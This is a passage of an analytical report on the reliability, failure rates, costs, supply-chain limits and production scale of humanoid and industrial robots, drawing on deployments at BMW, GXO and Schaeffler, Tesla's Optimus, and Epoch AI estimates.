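At three parts a cycle, those totals imply about 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars that Figure says the robots helped to build. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56% of the output that an 84-second cycle would allow. This doesn't prove that the robots worked slowly, since they may have been waiting for the rest of the line, or some of the hours may have gone on testing. The hours also amount to only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about half a year of weekdays at one workstation, which is less than "11 months" suggests.

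Figure has since retired the model. Interesting Engineering reports that roughly 40 of its successor, Figure 03, have gone to the same plant.

### Carrying bins and baskets

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility, has the longest record of paid work. It lifts plastic bins from mobile robots onto conveyors at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026) dates the work from June 2024, and by November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins there.

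The figure of 100,000 totes is smaller than it first appears, because it works out to about 270 per working day for the whole site. One robot moving a tote every minute could do that in four and a half hours. The robots may have been limited by how many totes arrived. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) still gave the same figure for the site a year later.

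At a South Carolina car-parts factory owned by the German company Schaeffler, Agility's robot Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. Each trip takes about a minute, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The robot works two four-hour shifts a day and recharges in between. Before it starts, Agility's engineers map the workplace and specify where to collect and leave each type of object, which is much like setting up an industrial arm, except that Digit can walk.

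The only success rate available for these sites is weak evidence. It comes from a post by an investor, Paradi Lab (2026), which gives "around 98% accuracy" for Schaeffler and GXO without defining accuracy. If the figure means that 98% of trips succeed, a robot making one trip a minute would fail nine or ten times in an eight-hour day.

Agility's stock-market filing reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). New Market Pitch estimates that about 75 of Agility's Digit robots are in service, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. At 75 robots, the average is roughly 870 hours each, or about five months of eight-hour workdays. Customers have been careful about adopting them. For example, Toyota's Canadian subsidiary tried three Digits for a year before it signed up for seven, according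 to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker* (2026).

One customer has published more complete results. Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026) describes a two-week trial of a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot took totes from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down for human operators. It moved 60 totes an hour, ran for more than 30 minutes at a stretch without help, stayed available for more than eight hours, and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Siemens says this met every target.

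A 90% success rate at 60 totes an hour would mean a failure every ten minutes. But at that success rate, the robot would get through 30 in a row only 4% of the time. Either its success rate was well above 90%, or it recovered from many failures by itself. Siemens reports the thresholds the robot passed instead of its actual scores, so we can't tell which. Siemens also sells software to humanoid makers, so it isn't a disinterested customer.

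### Chinese factories and Tesla

Chinese companies make far more humanoids than American ones but publish less about what the robots do. UBTech had built about 1,000 of its Walker S2 factory humanoids by the end of 2025, but Interesting Engineering notes that the evidence for them is orders and production counts, without independently verified operating hours. AgiBot passed 10,000 humanoids in March 2026, and The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) reports that the company now measures its robots' productive work, which would be much more informative than another production count.

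Some of the Chinese trials involve harder work than carrying bins. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment-factory robots from Aitu, a sewing-technology company. Separating two pieces of fabric is difficult for a robot because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

Tesla's Optimus has done little or no productive work. New Market Pitch puts the number deployed inside the company at about 1,000, but Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that they were there mainly for learning and data collection. In July he said that no humanoid could do generalized tasks, and that the demonstrations were pre-programmed or remote controlled. This is probably true of Optimus, because Musk had a strong incentive to claim more. It is too sweeping for humanoids in general, since Google DeepMind introduced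 a system the same month that can guide one through tasks lasting several minutes.

The news from autumn 2026 has mostly been about plans. GXO may deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO also expects to put Digits in two more warehouses in early 2027. Hexagon, another robot maker, wants to go from pilots to 1,000 of its Aeon humanoids (Koetsier, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, 2026). These plans show that large customers take the robots seriously, but not how well the robots perform. Robots already in factories are still slower than people, judging by the title of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

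### Why 99% reliability can fail in a factory

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time may be perfectly good at a job it does alone. On a production line, each product has to pass through many stations, and every station is another chance to fail. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, give the formula. If each of *n* stations works correctly with probability *ρ*, the chance of a cycle with no fault anywhere is

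*Y* = *ρⁿ*

If each of the 50 stations on a line independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 succeed in 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, of cycles. About two cycles in five therefore have a fault, although a 99% success rate would look excellent in a demonstration.

The table also shows some consequences, assuming the line has BMW's 84-second cycle and any fault stops the whole line. The last two columns give output as a share of what the line would produce without faults.

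| Reliability of each station | Cycles with no fault | Running time between faults | Output if a fix takes 1 minute | Output if a fix takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 3.5 minutes | 78% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 29 minutes | 97% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 4.7 hours | over 99% | 97% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that a line at 99% reliability needs someone watching it almost continuously, while at 99.99% people could handle the rare exceptions remotely. Repair time matters almost as much as the fault rate. A line at 99.9% with one-minute fixes produces as much as a line at 99.99% with ten-minute fixes.

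Real factories do better than these numbers because they keep a few spare parts between stations, so a short stop at one doesn't immediately halt the next. A robot that detects and corrects a bad placement also avoids the stop. Unnoticed faults are worse than the table suggests. If each of the 50 stations made a mistake on one product in 100 and nobody noticed, about 40% of the products would reach the end of the line with at least one defect.

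Whether a robot is good enough therefore depends on the layout. Fifty of Generalist's box-folding robots, each at its own table, would lose very little output at a 99% success rate because a failure stops only one of them. At the same success rate, a line that builds a gearbox in 50 consecutive steps would hardly run. Making robots involves many consecutive steps like these, so a network of robots that builds robots would need either very high reliability or very quick recovery.

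Very high reliability also takes a long time to prove. A robot that failed once in 10,000 cycles on average would have a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cycles without a failure. To be 95% confident that its robot is at least that reliable, a maker therefore needs about 30,000 faultless cycles. Figure's robots ran about that many in total at BMW, so even a perfect record would barely have been enough. The robot at Erlangen would have made only about 4,800 moves in two weeks of eight-hour weekdays.

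### Batteries

Sacra says Digit's battery lasts two to three hours under heavy use or up to eight hours with lighter work, while The Robot Report lists a 16-hour operating time, which presumably allows for recharging. Digit's four-hour shifts at Schaeffler are probably the best guide to how long it runs in practice. Apollo deals with limited battery life by using four-hour packs that people can swap.

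Agility aims for its next model, Digit 5, to work for 90 minutes and then charge for nine, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). At that rate, it could work almost 22 hours a day. It would also charge more than 14 times a day, or over 5,000 times a year, so the battery would have to withstand unusually heavy use. Early customers won't get the robot until 2027.

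Battery life is the least worrying limit on how long a robot can work, because a factory can plan to buy spare packs and more chargers. Breakdowns are harder to plan for when nobody knows how often they will happen.

### Wear and breakdowns

At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other hardware part. The forearm has to fit three joints into a small space that is hard to cool, and it also contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the computer. This suggests that the trouble was largely in the wiring and electronics and the fix was ordinary engineering.

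When the Chinese carmaker XPeng tried its IRON humanoid in its own factory, the hands wore out in a month, New Market Pitch reports. One case can't establish how long robot hands last in general, but it fits Brooks's complaint that nobody has built jointed fingers tough enough for industry. Digit, the humanoid with the most hours in paid work, doesn't need fingers for its job and avoids the problem by using simple grippers, which Sacra compares to mitts.

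There is even less evidence on gearboxes. Interesting Engineering reports that no maker has published multi-year field data on wear, because no humanoid has yet spent several years in continuous service. Experience with industrial arms helps only partly, since those arms are bolted to the floor and their gears don't take the shocks that walking causes.

Knowing the mean time between failures would answer many of these questions, but in April 2026 New Market Pitch found no published figure for any humanoid. Agility and Figure have both published their operating hours, so they would only have to add the number of failures. They must know that number, at least roughly, since their own technicians do the repairs. Figure says only that hardware failures were "minimal". That could describe one failure in 1,250 hours, or one every seven weeks or so of continuous work, but it could also describe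 five, or one about every ten days, which would make a large difference to a buyer.

In its filing, Agility assumes that Digit 5 has a working life of five years. At 20 hours a day, that is 36,500 hours for one robot, more than half the total logged by all Digits at all nine sites. The assumption may be right, but the company can't yet know that from experience.

### What a weekly repair would cost

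In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee argues that a robot isn't economically viable if a motor in its elbow grinds down after a week and it has to go back to the factory, no matter how much it can do while it works.

The share of time that a robot is available for work is

*A* = *T* / (*T* + *R*)

where *T* is the mean time between failures and *R* is the average time to repair it. If the robot runs for a week and then spends a week away, *A* is 50%, and the owner needs two robots for every job. If someone can replace the elbow on the spot in an hour, *A* is 99.4%.

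The cost of the repairs matters more. The $100,000 robot that works at half speed for half the hours does $65,700 of work a year. A $1,000 repair every week would use up $52,000 of that and stretch the payback time from 18 months to more than seven years. At $1,300 a repair, the robot would never pay for itself. A robot that worked as fast as a person around the clock would do $262,800 of work a year, which would easily cover the same repairs.

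Lee is therefore right about anything like today's robots, but a capable enough robot could survive weekly breakdowns if they were cheap and quick to fix. He accepts something close to this, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand or so bodies could constantly repair or replace robots that broke once a week. With millions of robots, repair becomes an industry of its own. If robots do that work, they have less time to make more robots, which lowers the reproduction rate that growth depends on.

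Agility says it has changed Digit 5 to make it easier to assemble and service, and Figure simplified its robot's wrist for similar reasons. But neither company has published how long a typical repair takes or how many hours of skilled labour it needs.

### Falls

Two-legged robots are harder to stop safely than industrial arms. When an arm malfunctions, cutting the power usually makes it safe, because brakes hold its joints in place. A humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, so it has to keep balancing during an emergency stop, even if the fault is in the system that keeps it upright.

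A falling robot can be dangerous. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands about 1.8 metres tall. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. It is about twice as heavy as its predecessor, which Contrary Research lists at 140 pounds (64 kg), so a fall from the same height would release about twice the energy. A robot's strength is a separate danger. Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull.

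So far, the usual safety measure has been to keep people away from the robots. Digit works behind a plexiglass barrier at Schaeffler because it can't detect people nearby. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that nobody could run 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needed its own enclosure. Digit 5 is supposed to work without barriers by using sensors to detect people, signaling before it moves, and stopping or sitting down if someone gets too close. A separate safety controller can intervene even if the robot loses its network connection. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, working without barriers was still a development goal in November 2026. Legged robots also remain less predictable around people than wheeled ones, as the Claims Journal article notes.

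Existing safety rules for industrial robots were largely written for machines that stay put when they stop. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their balance. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, so this one would be due around 2028. Without an agreed standard, each maker has to persuade each customer separately that its robot is safe to work beside, which slows adoption even if the robot is safe.

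A factory without people wouldn't need most of these protections. Safety rules are therefore a bigger obstacle in the first few years of growth, while robots and people share buildings, than in a fully automated economy later. Falls would still matter in a factory without people because they break robots and block aisles. None of the published results from BMW, GXO or Schaeffler includes a count of falls.

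### Learning reliability from narrow jobs

Robot makers reasonably reply that they learn to make robots reliable through narrow jobs. Agility Robotics says on its *Investor Relations* page that it is "starting with structured industrial environments", and Diez believes the route into people's homes "is through industry". Agility has long argued that humanoids must prove themselves over thousands of cycles before anyone treats them as practical tools, according to Robotics & Automation News.

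Running robots every working day at BMW exposed a weak forearm, which Figure fixed in the next model. Agility likewise uses data from its deployed robots to decide which skills to develop, and its Digit 5 has new legs designed for repeated heavy lifting. Cars and aircraft became reliable in much the same way, through a long series of failures in use.

However, only some experience carries over from one design to the next. Figure retired Figure 02 soon after it finished at BMW, and Agility is about to replace Digit 4 with a robot that weighs twice as much and has different legs and a different battery. Engineers keep the lessons, but they have to measure wear again on the new machine, and most of the 65,000 hours are little help in predicting how long its joints will last. Frequent redesign is a good way to improve a robot, but it also means that none of these robots yet has a known working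 life, which a mature design requires.

Developers who run a robot in one narrow job also learn more about its body than about other kinds of work. A robot could carry baskets for five years without learning how to replace a worn gearbox. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that when Figure tested its robots on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, they completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Without the company's data on human behaviour, the rate was 9%. That data came from recordings of people, and a fleet of robots loading sheet metal could not have supplied it.

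It is also hard to say how long the remaining improvement will take. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo eventually got a driverless service working, but it started with cars, which were already durable and easy to repair, so it mainly had to improve the software and sensors. Humanoid makers have to make the body and the policy reliable at the same time.

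## Can general-purpose robots be built cheaply and in large numbers?

Factories now build tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and the smallest models cost less than a used car. But most of these robots work in research, promotion or entertainment. Tesla, which has the most ambitious plans for a full-size working humanoid, is still changing the design of its robot's hands.

### Robots built, shipped and promised

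Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Manufacturers also built about 570,000 robotic arms that year, but at the recent growth rate, annual arm production would take about eight years to double. Humanoid production started from a few hundred machines, a number much easier to double than half a million.

Humanoid shipments kept growing at about the same rate in the first half of 2026, but counts of the total differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three of them. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives another, from the market research firm IDC, and Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report the highest.

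| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | close to 300% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| A Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | not given |
| A second Chinese industry body (China only) | over 40,000 | not given |

At the growth rates the three research firms report, humanoid shipments double every five to six months. Those rates imply that makers shipped between 4,700 and 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2025, so the firms roughly agree about 2025 and disagree mainly about 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from what each firm counts as a humanoid. AgiBot, the Chinese company that leads the market, sells full-size and half-size humanoids as well as a wheeled robot, which wouldn't qualify under ISO's definition.

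Figures for individual companies are even harder to compare, because some are for robots built and others are for robots shipped or only planned. The table lists these separately. AgiBot's total and the figure for its main rival, Unitree, come from China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). The Tesla figures come from Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

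| Company | Built or shipped | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 15,000 robots built by about mid-2026; over 8,600 humanoids shipped from January to June | |
| Unitree | 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 | |
| UBTech | about 1,000 Walker S2 humanoids built by the end of 2025 | |
| Tesla | several hundred a week in August 2026, mostly for its own use | over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, eventually 20,000 a week |
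| Figure | about 40 of its newest model at one BMW plant | |
| Apptronik | trials of its Apollo humanoid | up to 1,000 for GXO over four years, if trials succeed |

AgiBot and Unitree together account for about three-quarters of all shipments, according to ChinaTechNews. If that share applied to IDC's total, Unitree would have shipped about 10,000 humanoids in six months, more than AgiBot, which IDC ranks first. The two sources must be counting different things, so estimates of any one company's share are not very reliable.

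### Who buys them

Epoch AI finds that most humanoids sold so far can't do much useful work and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. AgiBot's recent customers seem to want them for entertainment and retail too. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 of its robots have performed and led tours at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, since late September, and that another 100 guide shoppers at the supermarket chain ASDA. The half-size model in the shops works more than ten hours a day. These are real jobs, and AgiBot should learn a good deal about wear from the long hours, but a shopping guide mostly has to walk, talk and attract attention.

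AgiBot's work for Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, is much closer to what an industrial explosion would need. AgiBot's G2 robots run a quality-inspection line for tablets in Nanchang, where they test sound, the screen interface and radio emissions at the factory's normal pace. This precise, repetitive work is a good sign, although Gasgoo doesn't report how many robots do it or how often people step in. The G2 also has wheels instead of legs.

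Chinese industry bodies describe the market more confidently. The report behind the count of 40,000 concludes that the sector has moved from small trials to routine deployment, citing the shipments as evidence. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), published the day after the report, described the leading makers as putting robots on "trial factory lines". The shipments would support the report's conclusion only if most of the robots had gone to factories and stayed there.

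### What the cheap ones can do

Few general-purpose robots are both cheap and useful. Unitree launched its G1 in May 2024 at $16,000 and its smaller R1 in July 2025 at $5,900. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and can carry only around 2 kg in each arm, and the basic versions of both robots come without working fingers. Unitree's full-size H1 cost about $90,000. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders at $20,000 for Neo, a taller robot with jointed hands, but it planned to have staff operate Neo remotely for chores the robot hadn't learned.

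A humanoid body can already cost less than the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a mass-produced robot worker, but bodies that cheap can't yet do the worker's job. Unitree's R1 costs $5,900, which at $30 an hour would buy less than 200 hours of human labour, or about five weeks. If an R1 could do even that much of a factory worker's job without much supervision, factories would have a strong reason to buy as many as Unitree could make. They mostly haven't, which is fairly strong evidence that the R1 can't do that much work.

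Four-legged robots have become much cheaper. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and Epoch AI puts the cheapest models at about $1,600, roughly the price of a good laptop. Yet factories built only about 81,000 of them in 2025, and they sell in tiny numbers compared with laptops, presumably because they have few uses beyond inspection, security and surveillance. Humanoids could become just as cheap and still not sell in the millions unless they also become more useful.

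The cost breakdown of a full-size robot is less certain, because Binder's split by industry is an assumption rather than a record of a factory's costs. Counting the joints gives a better idea of which parts matter. Epoch AI's fairly basic humanoid appears to contain 22 reducers. At illustrative prices of $100 and $1,000 each, they would add $2,200 or $22,000 to the robot's cost, and the higher figure is most of the price of Binder's whole machine. Precise, long-lived reducers cost more than crude ones, so the easiest way to make a humanoid cheaper, using crude reducers, is also likely to make it weak or short-lived.

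### Tesla's account of why Optimus is hard to make

On Tesla's (2026) second-quarter earnings call, in July, Elon Musk said that the Optimus robot would be the hardest product to scale that the company had ever made. He said that scaling gets harder as the share of new parts rises, and that every part in Optimus is new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windshields from existing suppliers. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," he said, so Tesla has had to create suppliers or make the parts itself. He expected output to follow an S-curve with a long, flat start.

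Chinese robot makers, by contrast, buy more than 90% of their key parts from domestic suppliers, according to China Money Network. Both accounts can be true, because those suppliers make parts for the robots that Chinese companies sell, many of which are small and lack complex hands. Tesla wants a hand at least as dexterous as a person's, and no supplier had a reason to make gears for one before Tesla asked. A supply chain exists for the humanoids already on sale, but a more capable robot may need a partly new one.

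Tesla's high-volume line in Fremont, California, began production in the autumn. It occupies the space where Tesla used to build the Model S and Model X and is designed to make a million robots a year. On the latest call, in October, Musk said most of the line was installed but that it would take at least a year to reach full speed, about 20,000 robots a week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If "several hundred" a week in August meant about 300, Tesla must double its output six more times to reach full speed. Doing that in a year would require doubling every two months. At the whole industry's recent pace, it would take three years.

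Musk said on the October call that production would also start slowly because Optimus has about 10,000 parts and the scarcest one sets the rate of production (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being on hand when needed, all 10,000 would be there only 37% of the time. The true odds are better because factories keep stocks and many of the parts are probably identical screws, but the arithmetic shows why a nearly complete supply chain can still produce very few robots.

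The Information's reporters found the same weaknesses inside the factory, where hands broke, parts arrived misaligned on the line and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Most of the finished robots stay at Tesla for testing and data collection. The ones that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla doesn't plan to sell this version because the commercial one has to meet stricter durability standards.

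Tesla's written third-quarter report is more upbeat. According to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, it describes the Fremont robots as the company's first of production quality and the current manufacturing process as suitable for a commercial product, although Tesla will keep changing the hardware and the process. This description falls short of level 8 on the Defense Department's manufacturing scale, which requires an essentially complete design and a stable supply chain. The report also leaves Optimus production capacity blank.

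Tesla's past targets are a poor guide to its output. According to the investor news feed Longport, it once planned 5,000 robots for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026, and reportedly gave up on the first target largely because of trouble with the hands. Even if Tesla had made 1,000 a week from the start of September, it would finish 2026 with fewer than 20,000. The company now expects to deliver its first robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, and Musk has warned investors not to expect large sales that year. In early December he still gave the last quarter of 2027 as the date for a useful Optimus at scale, but did not say how many robots that meant (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

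### Which parts would run out first

Suppose a robot that could do most manual work appeared tomorrow and everyone wanted one. Epoch AI asks how many humanoids the world's existing part suppliers could support. If suppliers make *Sᵢ* of part *i* each year and a robot needs *nᵢ* of them, then

maximum output = the smallest value of *Sᵢ*/*nᵢ*

The table gives the results for the scarcest parts. An encoder measures a joint's angle. Roller, lead and ball screws turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, which some humanoids use to drive their limbs.

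| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Lead screws or ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The supply of reducers limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times what makers built in 2025. Each robot needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and suppliers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Most other parts would not limit production. For example, factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

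These ceilings are too high in that they assume every reducer in the world goes into humanoids rather than industrial arms, so a real shortage would begin earlier. But they may be too low for some parts, because Epoch AI had little public data on them and thinks it probably undercounted their production. The table also leaves out AI chips, which are much harder to make than gears. Musk expects a chip shortage to limit Optimus unless Tesla builds its own chip plant.

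If humanoid output kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level, it would reach the reducer limit of 500,000 robots a year around the end of 2027. If Optimus used the same mix of reducers as Epoch AI's robot, Tesla's Fremont line alone, at full speed, would need twice as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes. That helps explain why Tesla designs its own gears. Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year from converted car factories is 2,000 times the present limit.

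Reducer production isn't especially difficult to expand, however. Reducer makers don't need clean rooms, and they work to tolerances of micrometres, whereas chip makers work in nanometres. Chinese firms have entered the business with lower margins and heavy investment, and they are often located near the robot makers who buy from them. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand.

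### What dexterous hands do to the limit

The robot in those calculations has simple hands. A dexterous hand needs a small actuator for nearly every joint that moves independently, and each actuator usually needs its own set of gears, called a reducer. Epoch AI warns that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if the industry followed Tesla, whose Optimus robot it says has roughly 50 actuators per hand. The figure of 50 looks doubtful, because the most complex hands in the recent survey have 20 to 22 separately controlled motions. It may be the total for both hands.

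Either way, the effect is large. Epoch AI's figures imply that each robot uses 12 strain-wave reducers, the compact type that suits wrists and fingers. World supply is about 12 million a year. The table shows what would happen if every finger actuator also used one.

| Hands | Strain-wave reducers per robot | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12 | 500,000 (planetary and cycloidal reducers run out first) |
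| 50 actuators across both hands | 62 | about 190,000 |
| 50 actuators in each hand | 112 | about 110,000 |

So dexterous hands could cut the limit by more than half and make strain-wave reducers the scarcest part. The calculation is crude because some hands use tendons, screws or tiny planetary gears instead. It could also be too optimistic, since finger reducers are much smaller than those today's factories make for arms, and a factory can't simply switch between sizes.

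Makers could avoid this by using grippers, which is roughly what Agility does with Digit. Epoch AI thinks the first big markets won't need full dexterity. The choice is harder for a network of robots that builds robots. Simple grippers would allow faster production but leave more of the fiddly assembly, such as assembling small gears and wiring a wrist, to people or special machines.

### How fast output could rise if robots worked

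Epoch AI looked at past surges in demand to estimate how quickly production could increase once a working robot existed. In the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. US synthetic rubber production, which had barely grown before the war, rose 4.65-fold a year, but building that industry still took four years of wartime effort. In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

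Epoch AI applies this to a scenario in which humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and demand then explodes because robots have become able to do most manual work. The historical cases suggest 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The analysis of factories and parts gives lower figures, because companies would spend much of 2028 building plants:

- 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable.
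- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time.
- More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple hands.

IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. If that is an annual figure, the doubling time would lengthen to about a year.

A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if budget is not a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West. American companies could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

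Epoch AI's estimate assumes that Agility's 70,000-square-foot plant in Oregon will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, but the plant currently makes only 150 to 500. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take 12 to 40 times as much floor space as estimated. The staffing estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 operators also looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at the Oregon plant, and the same density across the estimated 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000. These corrections make 10 million robots a year look harder to achieve, but they don't rule it out, because a larger factory should do much better than a small new one and 800,000 workers would still be a small share of the world's factory workforce.

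Epoch AI deliberately leaves out robots that build robots and AI that manages the expansion, so its estimate covers only direct growth. Even so, the estimate is surprisingly compatible with Binder's forecast of more than 20 million robots about four years after machines can do the work. If output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept doubling annually, the stock would pass 20 million around the end of 2031, four years after the surge began. If output reached only 2 million a year at the end of 2030, the stock would be about 4 million by then. Manufacturing limits could delay the early part of an industrial explosion by a few years, but they don't look like the main reason to doubt one. Both calculations begin when a capable robot already exists.

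### Are the designs converging?

If makers were settling on one design, their suppliers could invest in machinery for a few standard parts, and reducers would probably get cheaper quickly. There are some signs of convergence. Boston Dynamics replaced its hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024, and the other leading humanoids also use electric motors. Tesla executives said in October that most of the electromechanical design was gradually settling, with the hand as the main exception, according to 易. Their statement is the best evidence of convergence so far, although it concerns only one company, which has an interest in sounding close to finished.

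Makers agree on electric motors but still disagree about much else. Epoch AI finds that a humanoid can have 20 to 40 reducers. Some makers prefer strain-wave gearing, others use strong motors with low gear ratios, and others drive the limbs with screws. Each choice calls for different suppliers. Makers haven't settled on legs either. AgiBot sells both walking and wheeled robots, and the one it chose for the tablet factory has wheels, as did the robot in Siemens' trial. Wheels would remove one of Musk's worries, that someone has to carry a broken 70 kg Optimus away "like a body".

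Hands vary the most. Current models range from simple grippers through hands with six separately controlled motions to hands with more than 20. A Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts of Optimus and said its custom gears still raised doubts about reliability. Musk added that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as skin does. XPeng's robot also wore out its hands within a month. Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla and face the same difficulties.

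Companies also make significant changes from one model to the next. Figure rewired its robot's wrists, and Agility doubled Digit's weight and gave it new legs. Tesla already plans a fourth-generation Optimus with more parts made in-house, and aims to build 10 million a year at a factory in Austin, according to its *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). China alone has more than 400 humanoid models. If AgiBot and Unitree account for three-quarters of all shipments, the hundreds of other models averaged fewer than 20 robots each in the first half of 2026, even by IDC's count.

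The general-purpose robot industry is mostly in what Utterback calls the fluid phase. Small research and entertainment humanoids may be leaving that phase, because two companies dominate the market and prices have fallen quickly. The arms and legs of full-size robots seem to be heading the same way, but their hands are not, and the hands are the most important part to get right for factory work.

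### Does high volume mean the robot is ready?

High production numbers are reasonable evidence of a mature design. A company can't build thousands of robots a month without suppliers, test procedures and a design stable enough to repeat. AgiBot went from its 10,000th robot to its 15,000th in less than three months, a pace of at least 20,000 a year, which no company building prototypes by hand could match. Producing robots in volume also lowers costs and reveals defects. At least simple humanoids are not too intricate to mass-produce.

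But high production volumes don't show that the robots are worth using in a factory. Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production has grown faster than proven demand, and that it will be justified only if the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. The low prices and the list of buyers support Li, as does the order of events. Ford settled on the Model T before building millions, whereas several humanoid makers have built large factories while still redesigning their robots.

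Unlike with its cars, Tesla has no fleet of working robots to learn from, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At $100,000 each, 20,000 robots would cost $2 billion, a tenth of the roughly $20 billion that Tesla expects to invest in 2026. That could be worth the money if the robots' control policy lacks practice. But 20,000 robots would be more than all the humanoids built in 2025, and Tesla would be building them for practice because Optimus can't yet do the work it is meant for.

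## Could older, proven machines do the copying instead?

A network of machines that copies itself doesn't need humanoids. Industrial arms, lathes, presses, conveyors and excavators are already mature designs for narrow jobs. If machines like these could do nearly all the work of building more machines, Tesla's continuing trouble with its humanoid robot's fingers would hardly matter.

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect a mix of machines. They guess that many of the first robots will be humanoids because most equipment suits human workers, but that engineers will later gain a lot by dropping the human form. Binder expects a workforce of factory arms, mobile manipulators in many sizes, and self-driving excavators and cranes. These machines would only have to build, machine and assemble things. Such an economy could grow just as fast even if AI couldn't replace doctors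 or babysitters.

Binder adds that production requires dexterity today only because engineers designed every process for workers with hands. Fast growth would make that easier to change, because after three doublings seven-eighths of all factories would be new, and engineers could lay them out for arms and carts from the beginning. But a factory that needs no hands is also a new design that has to be tested, so Binder's argument moves some of the unfinished work from the robot to the factory. The amount of work depends on how much existing machines can already do.

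### Robots that make robots

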